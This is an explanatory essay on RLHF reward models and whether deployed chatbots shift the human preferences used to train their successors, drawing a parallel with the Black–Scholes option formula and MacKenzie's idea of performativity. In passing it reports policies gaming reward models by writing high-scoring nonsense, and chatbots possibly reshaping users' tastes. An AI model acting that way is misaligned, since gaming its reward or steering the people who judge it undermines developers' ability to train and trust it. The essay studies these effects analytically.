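# Feedback loops between deployed preference models and the human preferences that train their successors

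## How do AI systems learn from human preferences, and where could they change them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply tactful. It became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. Systems trained this way talk with large numbers of people, whose preferences may change as a result. If developers then train a new system on the changed preferences, the old system has helped to shape the new one's training data. Sociologists have described a similar feedback loop in finance, where traders' use of a pricing formula brought prices closer to those the formula predicted.

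### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

RLHF starts from a language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. At this stage, the model makes a poor assistant. In an example from Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book, a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. So developers first train the model on sample questions with good answers, until it reliably replies.

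Then they collect comparisons by having the model write two answers to a prompt (a user's question or request) and asking a person which is better. One prompt in the book is "How can I improve my sleep quality?" An early model's answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The newer style of answer states a goal, gives a numbered list for tonight and a bulleted list of daily habits, and ends with a rule of thumb. A rater who picks the longer answer has shown a preference, at least in this case, for long, heavily formatted answers.

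The raters are mostly paid workers, though some applications also show ordinary users two answers and ask them to choose. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an early interface at Anthropic in which a worker chatted with the model and marked a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. For training, the developers kept only which reply the worker preferred. That choice is only relative, because the rater picks one answer even if both are wrong.

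Nobody can ask a person about every answer a chatbot will ever write, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

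$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to about 73%, and a gap of 2 to about 88%. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if they chose the other.

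Raters often disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists agreement rates between 63% and 77%, among raters or between raters and researchers. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the task as inferring a hidden reward function from choices that are noisy and may come from people with different tastes. The formula does not distinguish noise from differences in taste. A 73% choice rate might come from one undecided person or from a group in which 73 people always want the lists and 27 never do, and the fitted gap is 1 in both cases.

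The reward model then takes the place of the rater. The model that writes the answers, called the policy, produces many of them, and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. If lists and headings raise the score, for example, the policy writes more of them. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model because, as Casper and colleagues note, policies trained without it often end up writing nonsense that scores highly.

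Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* compares responses from the Tülu 3 family of open models before and after preference training. Asked what RLHF is, the model wrote four plain paragraphs before the training. Afterward, it wrote a five-point numbered list with bold labels, followed by headed lists of applications and challenges. The developers had trained the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, using a variant of this method designed to control length. Lambert's explanation is that the average user often does like fuller answers, and that people judging quickly can mistake length for thoroughness.

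After release, developers can gather comparisons of the new policy's answers and, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, use them to refine the reward model further. This helps because a reward model is least reliable on kinds of answer that were missing from its training data, and a policy tends to drift towards those answers during training. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Others reward a model for passing automatic checks, for instance on a mathematics problem, where a rater's taste has little to do with the result. A feedback loop through human preferences would therefore matter most for style, tone and judgement.

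### Two meanings of "preference model"

The literature uses "preference model" for two different things. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), it is the trained network that scores answers, also called the reward model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), it is the formula that researchers assume people follow when they choose, such as Bradley–Terry. "Choice model" is a clearer name for this second meaning. Researchers assume a choice model before raters compare any answers, and they don't train it.

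The assumption can be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains fifty for reaching a goal. Shown two short stretches of play, a person might prefer the one that collected more points, or the one with better decisions even if it collected fewer. Either preference can be modelled with the S-shaped curve above, replacing the score with the points collected or with a measure of how good the decisions were. A learning algorithm that assumes one while people follow the other will infer their goals incorrectly. For single chatbot replies, the difference between these choice models mostly disappears.

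Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, chose the name "reward model" for the trained network because developers use it as a target for optimisation, and because they did not want to suggest that it accurately represents human values. The distinction between a reward model and a choice model also matters when people are said to come to "fit the model". People might come to like the answers that a reward model scores highly, or to choose in the way that a choice model assumes, and either could happen without the other.

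### The two links of a loop

The influence link is the effect that a deployed policy may have on what people later prefer. For example, someone who has read neatly sectioned answers for a year may start to find a plain paragraph lazy. The return link is the path by which those later preferences enter a successor model's training data.

A closed loop needs both links, and the same preference must pass through both. If users acquire the taste for formatting but the developer trains the next model on comparisons from before the release, the successor learns the users' old taste. If the developer collects fresh comparisons every month but the chatbot does not affect users' tastes, the successor follows those tastes, including any changes that would have happened without the model (exogenous drift). There is also no loop in formatting if a chatbot changes its users' taste in formatting while its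 developer collects judgements only on whether computer code is correct. The definition leaves open the factual question of which data laboratories use.

Writers on reinforcement learning described parts of this feedback loop early on. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, used a thermostat to distinguish several kinds of feedback. An ordinary thermostat reacts to the temperature, which they call control feedback. A smart thermostat also revises its own rule based on how well it has performed, which they call behavioural feedback. Households with finer control over their heating may also come to expect a different kind of comfort, and so change the load on the electricity grid. They call this exo-feedback, because the domain itself shifts in response to the deployed policy. They added that ordinary predictive models can produce the same effect once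 developers retrain them on fresh data. This problem belongs to performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict. The "exo" is short for "exogenous", which here means outside the algorithm's own specification. Exo-feedback covers changes that the deployed policy helps to cause, whereas exogenous drift is change that the policy does not cause.

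In *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), Lambert and Calandra applied the idea to chatbots. They wrote that retraining reward models on user data "induces a second feedback loop" around the inner one, in which the policy writes and the reward model scores. They saw this partly as a remedy, citing a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, on how ChatGPT's developers used repeated rounds to reduce faults such as evasiveness and verbosity. Retraining on user data can therefore shorten answers as well as lengthen them, if users complain about the length. Lambert and colleagues were more worried in their history of RLHF. They expected that tuning popular models on user experience could produce complicated dynamics, with wanted capabilities appearing and disappearing between rounds, and they asked whether repetitive labelling might itself shift raters' preferences. These papers were conceptual and did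 not measure changes in anyone's preferences.

### Four sources of an apparent change in preference

Suppose a developer collects two batches of comparisons a year apart, each pairing a long, heavily formatted answer with a short plain one. The long answer wins 60% of the time in the earlier batch and 73% in the later one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the score gap has grown from about 0.4 to 1. At least four things could explain the change, including that people have come to like formatting more.

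**Changed values** are preference shifts in the strict sense, in which the same people, looking at the same pairs under the same instructions, now care more about formatting. The newsletter Interconnects, quoting a paper on recommendation systems, lists psychological effects that could change preferences, including the mere-exposure effect (people tend to like what they meet often), operant conditioning (they return to what has rewarded them) and hedonic adaptation (pleasure in anything new fades). Hedonic adaptation would work against a lasting taste for lists. The shift may also have causes other than the chatbot. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, observes that preferences drift constantly with experience, and a rater whose employer has switched to bulleted memos might pick up a preference for lists at work.

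Such a shift is hard to establish in a single person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined the choices of people in PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on AI answers. People's explicit requests about length tracked the weight they gave to length when choosing. But estimates for individuals based on short histories of choices reproduced poorly, so a handful of choices from before and after a suspected shift would be weak evidence of whether one rater's taste had changed.

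**Changed expression.** People's values stay the same, but the way they turn them into choices changes. A developer might cut the time allowed per comparison, and hurried raters might fall back on length as a sign of effort. New instructions might tell raters to reward "completeness". Raters might also simply become more consistent. Suppose the true gap in value stays at 0.4 but choices become less random, so that the formula multiplies the gap by 2.5. The long answer then wins 73% of the time. The choices determine only the product of the gap and the multiplier, and the usual fitting procedure treats the whole product as the gap in value.

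In the vehicle-game experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed the preferences people expressed without changing the points in the game. They tried to make people's choices follow a particular choice model. Showing people the underlying quantities, or training them to follow the model, brought their choices close to the target. Rewording the question worked only in some settings. In a follow-up, the trained habit did not carry over to one new task, possibly because the procedure had tired people out. The game, played on a grid with coins, is quite different from a chatbot conversation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, so knowing about the feedback loop can change the answers people give.

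Preference data can change because the raters change, even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose one group picks the long answer 80% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time. An even mix of the two picks it 60% of the time, but if the first group's share rises to 82.5%, the total rises to 73%. This is a real concern because rater pools can have a distinctive makeup. Casper and colleagues report that about half of OpenAI's raters in one project were Filipino or Bangladeshi, about half were aged 25 to 34, and OpenAI had selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers. A new contractor can bring in a different pool. When feedback comes from users, the deployed model may itself change who gives it, because people who dislike long answers can leave for another product, and those who stay supply the next batch of data.

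Raters' choices can change because the answers they compare have changed, since developers prefer to collect comparisons on the output of their current models. A year ago, the long answer about sleep may have been padded with repetition. The newer policy's long answer may be well organised, and the same raters who gave the old one a gap of 0.4 might give this one a gap of 1. The short answers may also have got worse, if training has given the policy little practice in writing them.

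This last case can reinforce itself even if human values stay fixed. Casper and colleagues describe how features the reward model overrates become steadily more common in the feedback data, while underrated ones disappear. If the reward model overrates formatting, the policy formats more, and after some rounds both answers in nearly every pair have headings and lists. Raters then have no plain answer to choose, so the comparisons can no longer correct the error.

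The program that fits the reward model receives pairs of answers and the choice made in each pair. With the numbers above, it estimates the same wider gap in all four cases, so training pushes the next policy equally towards longer answers about sleep.

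## How did an option-pricing formula come to fit the market that used it?

Preference data and market prices can both shift for several reasons that look the same in the numbers. Sociologists of finance encountered this problem in the history of the Black–Scholes–Merton formula, which prices options, a type of financial contract. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, its prices were well above the formula's. By the mid-1980s the two were very close, but they diverged again after the stock market crash of 1987. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, argued that traders helped bring prices into line with the formula by using it, and that one of its uses may also have helped end that match.

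### What the formula calculates

An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and a call lets its holder buy it for $100 in a year. If the share then costs $120, the holder can buy it for $100 and sell it for $120, making $20 before subtracting the price of the call. If the share costs $90, the holder lets the call lapse and loses only the price paid for it.

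Around 1970 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton found that, under certain assumptions, the value of the call does not depend on how likely the share is to rise. In a simplified example without interest, the share will end the year at either $120 or $90. A trader sells one call and buys two-thirds of a share for $66.67. If the share rises, the holding is worth $80 and the trader pays the call's owner $20. If it falls, the holding is worth $60 and the trader pays nothing. The trader has $60 either way. A certain $60 should cost $60 today, so the trader must receive the other $6.67 for the call, whatever the odds of a rise.

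If the call sold for $9, a trader could sell it, buy the two-thirds of a share with that $9 and a loan, and keep $2.33 in both outcomes. Trading that profits from a price discrepancy at little or no risk is called arbitrage. Enough of it should push the call's price back towards $6.67.

Real share prices can move at any moment and by any amount, so the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares held. Black and Scholes assumed that prices follow a random walk in which proportional changes have the bell-shaped normal distribution, where very large moves are extremely rare. Economists call this a log-normal random walk. With continuous adjustment, the price of a call comes out as

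$$C = S\,N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2)$$

$$d_1 = \frac{\ln(S/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)\,T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \qquad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here $S$ is the share price, $K$ the strike price, $T$ the time left in years, $r$ the interest rate on a riskless loan and $\sigma$ the volatility, a measure of how much the share price fluctuates. $N(d)$ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below $d$. The number of shares to hold against each call is $N(d_1)$, which corresponds to the two-thirds in the toy case. If a share trades at $100, interest is 5% and volatility is 20%, the formula gives a price of $10.45 for a one-year call with a strike price of $100. At a volatility of 30%, it gives $14.23.

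Traders can look up every input except volatility, which they have to estimate. They can also use the formula to work backwards from an option's price to its "implied volatility". If the call in this example sells for $14.23, its implied volatility is 30%. Volatility is a property of the share, so under the formula all options on a share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. This became the main test of the formula.

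The two economists' 1973 paper also assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow the full price of a share at the riskless rate, and that short selling carries no penalty. (A short seller borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less.) *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes these assumptions as wildly unrealistic for 1973. Brokers charged high commissions. A Federal Reserve rule, Regulation T, stopped investors from buying shares entirely on credit. People who lent shares to short sellers held the proceeds of the sale and passed on little or none of the interest. Even a tiny commission makes continuous adjustment impossible, because trading at every instant would cost an infinite amount. Black knew this, and later published an article on the holes in the formula.

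### Chicago, 1973 to 1986

Before 1973, Americans bought options through brokers in a small, informal New York market. Black and Scholes tested their formula on one broker's diaries and found that it fit roughly, though sellers generally got higher prices than the formula gave. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973, trading standard contracts on an organised floor. It began with calls on sixteen stocks, according to Cox and Rubinstein (1985), and within ten years exchanges listed options on nearly four hundred.

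Mathew Gladstein, a trader at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening. MacKenzie and Bamford recount his memories of that day in New Left Review. Calls were trading 30 to 40% above the model's prices, and Gladstein phoned Scholes and told him, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and stood by it. Gladstein then went to ask the bank for more money so he could sell options that now looked overpriced.

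The 30 to 40% figure is one trader's memory of one day, but Dan Galai, a student of Scholes, also found in a study that early Chicago prices departed from the formula, by even more than New York's had.

Few traders could work out the formula in their heads on a crowded trading floor. Black sold them printed sheets of theoretical prices, which some quoted as their own. Subscribers also received instructions for spreading, a form of arbitrage that involved finding two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, then buying the one with the lower volatility and selling the other.

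In the example of the $100 share, a one-year call with a strike price of $100 sells for $10.45, which implies a volatility of 20%. A one-year call with a strike price of $110 sells for $8.03, which implies 25%. At 20% it would cost only $6.04. A spreader buys the first call and sells the second, which pushes the first price up and the second down and moves the two implied volatilities towards each other. The spreader needs no opinion on whether the share's true volatility is 20% or 25%, or on where the share price is heading.

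Over the same years, conditions on the exchange moved closer to the formula's assumptions. Trading costs fell, partly because technology improved and partly because politicians and economists pressed for freer markets. The formula also caused some of the change. Regulators let professional options traders borrow the whole cost of the shares they held as a hedge, as long as the number of shares was close to the number calculated from the theory. MacKenzie calls this a "delightfully direct loop", because the regulators had used the model to make one of its assumptions true for those traders.

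The theory also made options more respectable. When the exchange's founders were seeking permission to open, one regulator compared options to marijuana and thalidomide. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, believed that Black and Scholes's work ended talk of options as gambling. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) concluded that the theory succeeded both because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage.

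Mark Rubinstein, a financial economist who had also traded options, ran the most thorough early tests of the fit. He used the exchange's electronic record of transactions to study the thirty most active classes of option from August 1976 to August 1978. Because the same option could trade at several prices while the share price stayed constant, Rubinstein used weighted averages. In an example from the study that MacKenzie (2006) gives in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the same Polaroid call traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50 while the share price stayed at $37.50. Rubinstein also discarded every record from the first and last 1,000 seconds (about seventeen minutes) of the day, because early trades often carried out orders left over from the day before and some late trades were made to change the deposits that traders had to keep.

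MacKenzie thinks these were sensible choices, but notes that they removed some of the most frantic trading and relied on a view of what natural trading looks like. Theory can enter even earlier, when the data are compiled. The standard database of American share prices, compiled at the University of Chicago, was checked for typing errors with software that flagged any price that jumped by more than 10% plus a dollar and then jumped back by a similar amount. The compilers justified the rule by saying that successive price changes are nearly independent, which is close to the random walk hypothesis that economists later used the data to test.

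The formula did well on Rubinstein's tests by the standards of social science. MacKenzie reports that by the second half of the 1970s, the differences between its prices and market prices were too small to matter economically. The fit was even closer for options on stock indices, which arrived in the early 1980s. The blog Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide* quotes MacKenzie and Millo's figure of a typical deviation of less than 1% for index options by 1986.

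The 35% figure for 1973 and the 1% figure for 1986 are not directly comparable. The first compares the price of calls on single stocks with a theoretical price based on an estimate of volatility, while the second is for index options. Rubinstein's test measures something else, which is whether options on the same share are priced consistently with one another. Every option on a share could be expensive and still pass if all of them implied the same excessive volatility. The claim that prices came to fit the formula therefore covers both a fall in the general level of prices and a narrowing of the differences between options. The evidence that traders' use of the formula was responsible is better for the narrowing, because traders used the sheets to trade on those differences.

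### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever. The broader S&P 500 index fell about 20%. Futures on that index, which are contracts to buy or sell it at a set price on a later date, fell 29%. Rubinstein and Jens Jackwerth later calculated that if prices followed a log-normal random walk, the probability of the fall in futures would have been $10^{-160}$. That is so small that it is sensible to conclude prices don't follow such a walk.

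Some of the selling that day followed from the same theory. In 1976 the economist Hayne Leland had realised that investors could imitate a put option. A put protects its holder against a fall by fixing a price at which to sell, but it is expensive. The Black–Scholes–Merton reasoning shows how to get a similar result by trading the underlying shares. Leland and others sold this strategy to pension funds and other large investors as "portfolio insurance".

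Using the formula to protect a portfolio means selling shares as their price falls. Suppose a fund wants to protect a $100 share against falling below $90 over the next year, with interest at 5% and volatility at 20%. Under the formula, it holds about 0.81 of a share and keeps the rest in cash. If the price drops quickly to $80, it should hold only about 0.41, so it has to sell roughly half of its holding into a falling market. One fund can do this unnoticed, but when many do it at once, their sales lower the price, which requires more sales. The theory assumes that investors can trade at the going price without moving it. Leland recalled his firm's trader warning that the sales the formula required that day would drive prices to zero.

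MacKenzie treats portfolio insurance as a possible cause of the crash, but how much it contributed seems impossible to determine. Many people had expected some fall in share prices, and funds using portfolio insurance were far from the only sellers.

The change in option prices after the crash is much clearer. Before the crash, a graph of implied volatility against strike price was roughly flat, as the formula implies. Afterwards it sloped, because puts that pay out only after a large fall had become expensive relative to the formula. Traders call this slope the volatility skew. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* dates the skew to the crash and shows it in S&P 500 options in January 1994, more than six years later. Rubinstein wrote in *Implied Binomial Trees* that the formula had become increasingly unreliable in the markets where one would expect it to work best.

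Some of the skew is to be expected from traders who have just learned that markets can fall 20% in a day. But MacKenzie cites work by Jackwerth that found the skew too large for this to explain all of it. MacKenzie tentatively suggests that it arose to protect the options market. The crash nearly set off a chain of bankruptcies among the firms that keep trading going, and higher prices for crash protection compensate the people who would have to pay out in another crash.

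### What MacKenzie means by performativity

The word "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for remarks that do something instead of describing something. Saying "I apologise", for example, is itself an apology. The sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, arguing that economics shapes the economy it describes. MacKenzie found this claim too loose to investigate and split it into four categories, some contained within others.

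**Generic performativity** means only that people outside universities use some piece of economics. The sheets on the Chicago trading floor are enough to establish it.

**Effective performativity** is the part of generic performativity in which using a theory makes a difference. It is harder to show, because people can use a theory without its changing anything. Critics have suggested that the American auctions of radio spectrum, a celebrated use of game theory, might have turned out much the same without it.

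Effective performativity includes two categories that concern the model's accuracy. In **Barnesian performativity**, using a model makes economic processes more like the model's description of them. It is named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, who wrote about social facts that hold because people act as if they hold, such as pieces of paper being money because everyone treats them as money. In **counterperformativity**, using the model makes the processes less like its description. If using the model affects the processes without changing its accuracy, the performativity is effective but fits neither category.

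In 1948 the sociologist Robert K. Merton, father of the economist, described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", a belief that makes itself true. For example, a rumour that a sound bank is failing can lead its customers to withdraw their money until it does fail. The term was already well known, but MacKenzie chose not to use it, partly because he wanted terms that treated the strong cases as part of something more general, the building of economics into the way markets work. He also thought "prophecy" put too much weight on what people believe. A clerk can follow a procedure that uses the formula while doubting the formula, or without knowing it exists.

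The remaining reason matters most for judging MacKenzie's claim. Merton's term suggests that the belief was initially false or arbitrary, but MacKenzie did not think that just any formula could have made itself true. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published a formula that gave double the right price, and everyone had adopted it. In the toy case, the call would sell for $13.33 instead of $6.67. Anyone who sold it and bought two-thirds of a share would be certain to make $6.67, while buyers would lose on average. If the formula had given half the right price, sellers would have lost and the arbitrage would have run the other way. In either case, people would have kept exploiting the error until the price moved.

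That argument works well against large pricing errors but less well against small ones, which trading costs can hide. Black himself once proposed calling a market efficient if prices were within a factor of two of value. The skew suggests that arbitrage leaves prices some room to vary, because traders have kept up a pattern of prices since 1987 that is plainly different from the earlier one.

MacKenzie proposed detecting Barnesian performativity by comparing prices and market conditions before and after a model comes into wide use. If they have moved towards the model, that is consistent with performativity, but he notes that it isn't proof, because they might have moved anyway. Ideally one would compare the same market with and without the model, but real markets that differ in their use of a model nearly always differ in other ways too.

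The test is hard to apply in Chicago because the formula was published the year the exchange opened. Before then, brokers faced little competition and sold options to a public that couldn't easily compare contracts. Afterwards, professionals competed to buy and sell standard contracts, which alone could have brought prices down. MacKenzie and Bamford accept that nobody can be certain how much of the fall was due to the model rather than the new market.

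### Three ways for a model to undermine itself

A model is counterperformative when its use causes the market to depart from it. If share prices had never followed a log-normal random walk, the formula would have been wrong in 1987 whether or not anyone used it, and the term would not apply. MacKenzie and Bamford describe three mechanisms of counterperformativity and say that other researchers may well find more.

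They see hedging as the mechanism in the 1987 crash. The trades that the model prescribes to reduce risk disturb the price of the asset being traded. Traders call this a "gamma trap", after the Greek letter for how fast the required hedge changes as the price moves. Gamma traps can also occur outside portfolio insurance. For example, a trader can be caught in one when the price is rising if the model requires buying more as it rises.

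In the second mechanism, people game a model that someone else uses to regulate them. The example is the banking crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies used mathematical models to grade bundles of mortgages and other loans, and many large investors could hold only or mainly bundles with good grades. The agencies published the models and let banks download them as software. A bank could then try different combinations of loans to find the one that paid the most interest while still earning the grade it wanted. Some banks automated the search. Riskier borrowers pay higher interest, so the search tended to find the riskiest loans that could pass.

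Default rates for bundles of mortgages to risky borrowers were around a hundred times higher than the agency Standard & Poor's had assumed in its 2006 model. MacKenzie and Bamford argue that the assumptions were defensible given the experience available in 2006, but that banks then used the model to build securities unlike those behind that experience. They also say that the causes of the crisis go far beyond this process, so the hundredfold gap cannot be attributed to gaming alone.

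The third mechanism is deliberate. The Options Clearing Corporation stands between the buyer and the seller of every exchange-traded option in the United States, and it protects itself by collecting deposits called margin. Models used to set margin were once commonly based on the normal distribution. Under such a model, an extreme price move is so unexpected that the volatility estimate jumps when one happens. The required deposits then jump too, so traders have to find cash during a crisis, which may make prices even more unstable.

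So the corporation switched to a type of distribution that the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had recommended for prices in the 1960s, in which extreme moves are fairly common. Estimates made with this distribution barely change when a crash comes, and neither do the deposits. The corporation made the switch so that catastrophes would become less likely than its model assumed, which makes this the only one of the three cases in which people wanted the model to become less accurate.

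### The objections

After 1987, option prices stopped fitting the formula, a departure known as the skew. MacKenzie uses it to argue against the view that the formula was simply the right way to price options and traders took a few years to learn it. If that view were correct, prices would have come to fit the formula with or without Black's sheets, and performativity would not help explain the fit. But traders who had discovered the correct formula should have kept using prices that fitted it.

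This answer is reasonable, but the formula could also have been right for the calmer market of the 1970s and wrong for the one that followed. In *Mispricing of S&P 500 Index Options*, Constantinides, Jackwerth and Perrakis compared option prices with the index's actual returns, looking for cases in which a trader could do better at no extra cost. Prices from before the crash followed the formula reasonably well, but they were wrong for the index's historical returns. This should not happen in a market that had simply discovered the right prices, but it might if traders had taken their prices from a formula. The data begin in 1986, however, so they don't settle what happened in the 1970s.

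Brisset (2017) argues in *On Performativity* that the formula never became self-fulfilling, and takes the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world had never fitted the underlying theory. Option prices may have matched the formula's outputs for a while, but share prices did not follow the random walk that the formula requires.

MacKenzie had largely conceded the point about share prices in advance. In his 2003 article, he wrote that several of the formula's assumptions became more realistic but that log-normality did not. He and Brisset differ over how much of the theory has to come true. Brisset requires the world to have come to fit the theory, which it didn't. Barnesian performativity requires only that some part of the world moved closer to the model because people used it, and option prices could do that even if share prices did not. The crash doesn't refute this weaker claim, but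 the claim then covers only option prices between roughly 1973 and 1987, which is much narrower than "finance theory made itself true".

The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to the word "performativity". In Austin's examples, saying something is the same event as doing it, so saying "I promise" is making a promise rather than causing one. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, points out that nobody sets an option price just by stating a formula. Traders have to read the formula, trust it, calculate with it and place orders, and each of these steps is an ordinary cause. Austin classed the effects of speech separately. Saying "I would shoot you" is a threat, while any alarm the listener feels is a further consequence.

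MacKenzie and Bamford agree with this entirely, and describe their subject as causal effects. MacKenzie had already replaced his label "Austinian performativity" with "Barnesian", though Mäki observes that the definition stayed the same. Mäki did not dispute the history, and set aside the question of whether the evidence supports it. If the relation is causal, establishing it requires a reason to think that prices would have been different without the formula, as well as evidence that traders used it and that prices came to match it.

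If people priced options in much the same way before 1973, the formula may have changed pricing less than it seems. Mixon (2009), who studied nineteenth-century options, concluded that the model "formalized and refined" what option traders were already doing. Trading volume rose sharply after 1973, but not every aspect of pricing changed as abruptly. Mixon credits the growth directly to the exchanges and gives option theory a key supporting role.

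Some of MacKenzie's own material fits this view, since it shows that the method and most of the intuition existed before 1973. In 1877 the London broker Charles Castelli noted that options cost more in turbulent periods. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier derived option values from a random walk and found a reasonable match with prices in Paris. In 1967 the mathematician Edward Thorp and the economist Sheen Kassouf published a book on hedging options with shares. Their method used the same hedge ratio that Black and Scholes later derived. Thorp also reached essentially the same pricing formula by what he called guesswork.

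Yet Thorp and Kassouf's hedges earned far more than the riskless rate of interest. If prices had already fitted the formula, a properly hedged position would have earned only that rate. Thorp had no reason to believe the central argument of Black, Scholes and Merton, because his own returns contradicted it. A few people knew how to value options before 1973, but market prices still did not match the values they calculated. After 1973, many more traders did similar calculations from the same printed sheets, on an exchange where they could act on the results within minutes.

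Nobody seriously disputes that Chicago traders used the formula, that prices fitted it much better by the end of the 1970s than at the start, or that the fit for index options broke down after the crash and did not return, but the causes are disputed. The narrowing of implied volatilities is the best evidence for the formula's influence, because there is a known mechanism, a written instruction to traders and a test of the quantity they were trading on. Even in this case, there is no otherwise identical exchange without the sheets for comparison. Competition on the new exchange could also explain the fall in the overall level of prices, and the surviving evidence cannot separate its effect from the formula's. Portfolio insurance's contribution to the crash could have been large or small.

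## Does the finance account carry over to preference models?

MacKenzie's categories depend on comparing a model with what it describes. The option formula describes prices, while a reward model describes people's choices. A reward model's fit is therefore its accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which people pick the answer it scores higher.

A reward model is in one respect easier to test than the formula was, because it gives one definite prediction for each pair once its training ends, whereas the formula's price depended on an estimate of volatility. Human choices are less consistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the pairs in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20% of the time, more often when the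 choice was hard.

### The four categories

Generic performativity requires only that somebody outside research uses the model. A reward model that a developer used to train a released chatbot meets this requirement, unlike one that academics only download and score against other reward models. The developer's training records would be enough to show that use.

For effective performativity, that use has to make a difference to people's choices. A change in the chatbot's answers isn't enough, because the training is meant to change them. To test for an effect on choices, researchers could give one group of people a chatbot trained against the reward model, and a similar group the same chatbot without that stage of training. Some months later, both groups would compare the same pairs of answers. If their choices differed by more than chance, the reward model would have had an effect. The second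 group needs a chatbot too, because using any chatbot might change people.

The Barnesian case needs a frozen copy of the reward model, saved on the day of release. The reward model is Barnesian if the frozen copy predicts fresh human choices better after deployment than before, because people's preferences moved towards its scores. The word "because" can be written as an inequality. Let $A(R_0, Q, P)$ be the accuracy of the frozen model $R_0$ on a set of answer pairs $Q$, when people's choices follow the pattern $P$. Then

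$$A(R_0,\, Q,\, P_{\text{deployed}}) \;>\; A(R_0,\, Q,\, P_{\text{not deployed}})$$

The model, pairs, people and date are the same on both sides, and only the deployment differs. Nobody can observe the same people both with and without the deployment, so researchers have to estimate the right-hand side, for instance from people who did not use the chatbot.

In the counterperformative case, the inequality is reversed. Choices can also change without affecting accuracy, which would be effective performativity only. For example, users might come to value humour, which the reward model ignores, and the funnier answer might score higher about half the time.

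### A rise from 70% to 74%

Suppose the frozen model predicts 70% of choices correctly just before release and 74% a year later. With 500 comparisons in each batch, the standard error of the difference is nearly 3 points, so the rise could plausibly be due to chance. Larger batches could rule out chance, but not several other explanations.

Accuracy may have risen because the pairs became easier. Suppose the model is right on 85% of easy pairs, where one answer is plainly better, and on 60% of close ones. If easy pairs make up 40% of the first batch, its overall accuracy is 70%. If they make up 56% of the second, its accuracy rises to 74%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

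A change of raters can do the same. If one group agrees with the model 80% of the time and another 60%, an even mix gives 70%, and a mix with 70% from the first group gives 74%. Greater consistency has the same effect. If people had a 70% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer in every pair, making their choices 23% more consistent would raise that chance to 74%. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) offers some help with this problem. It argues that the time a person takes to choose carries information about the strength of the preference that the choice alone does not.

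Tracing the rise to the deployed chatbot would also not show that people's preferences had changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates changes that a model causes from changes with outside causes, and changes in the inputs from changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. A hospital's triage model, for example, may change which patients arrive without changing how their symptoms relate to outcomes. A new chatbot likewise changes which answers people compare, even if their preferences stay the same.

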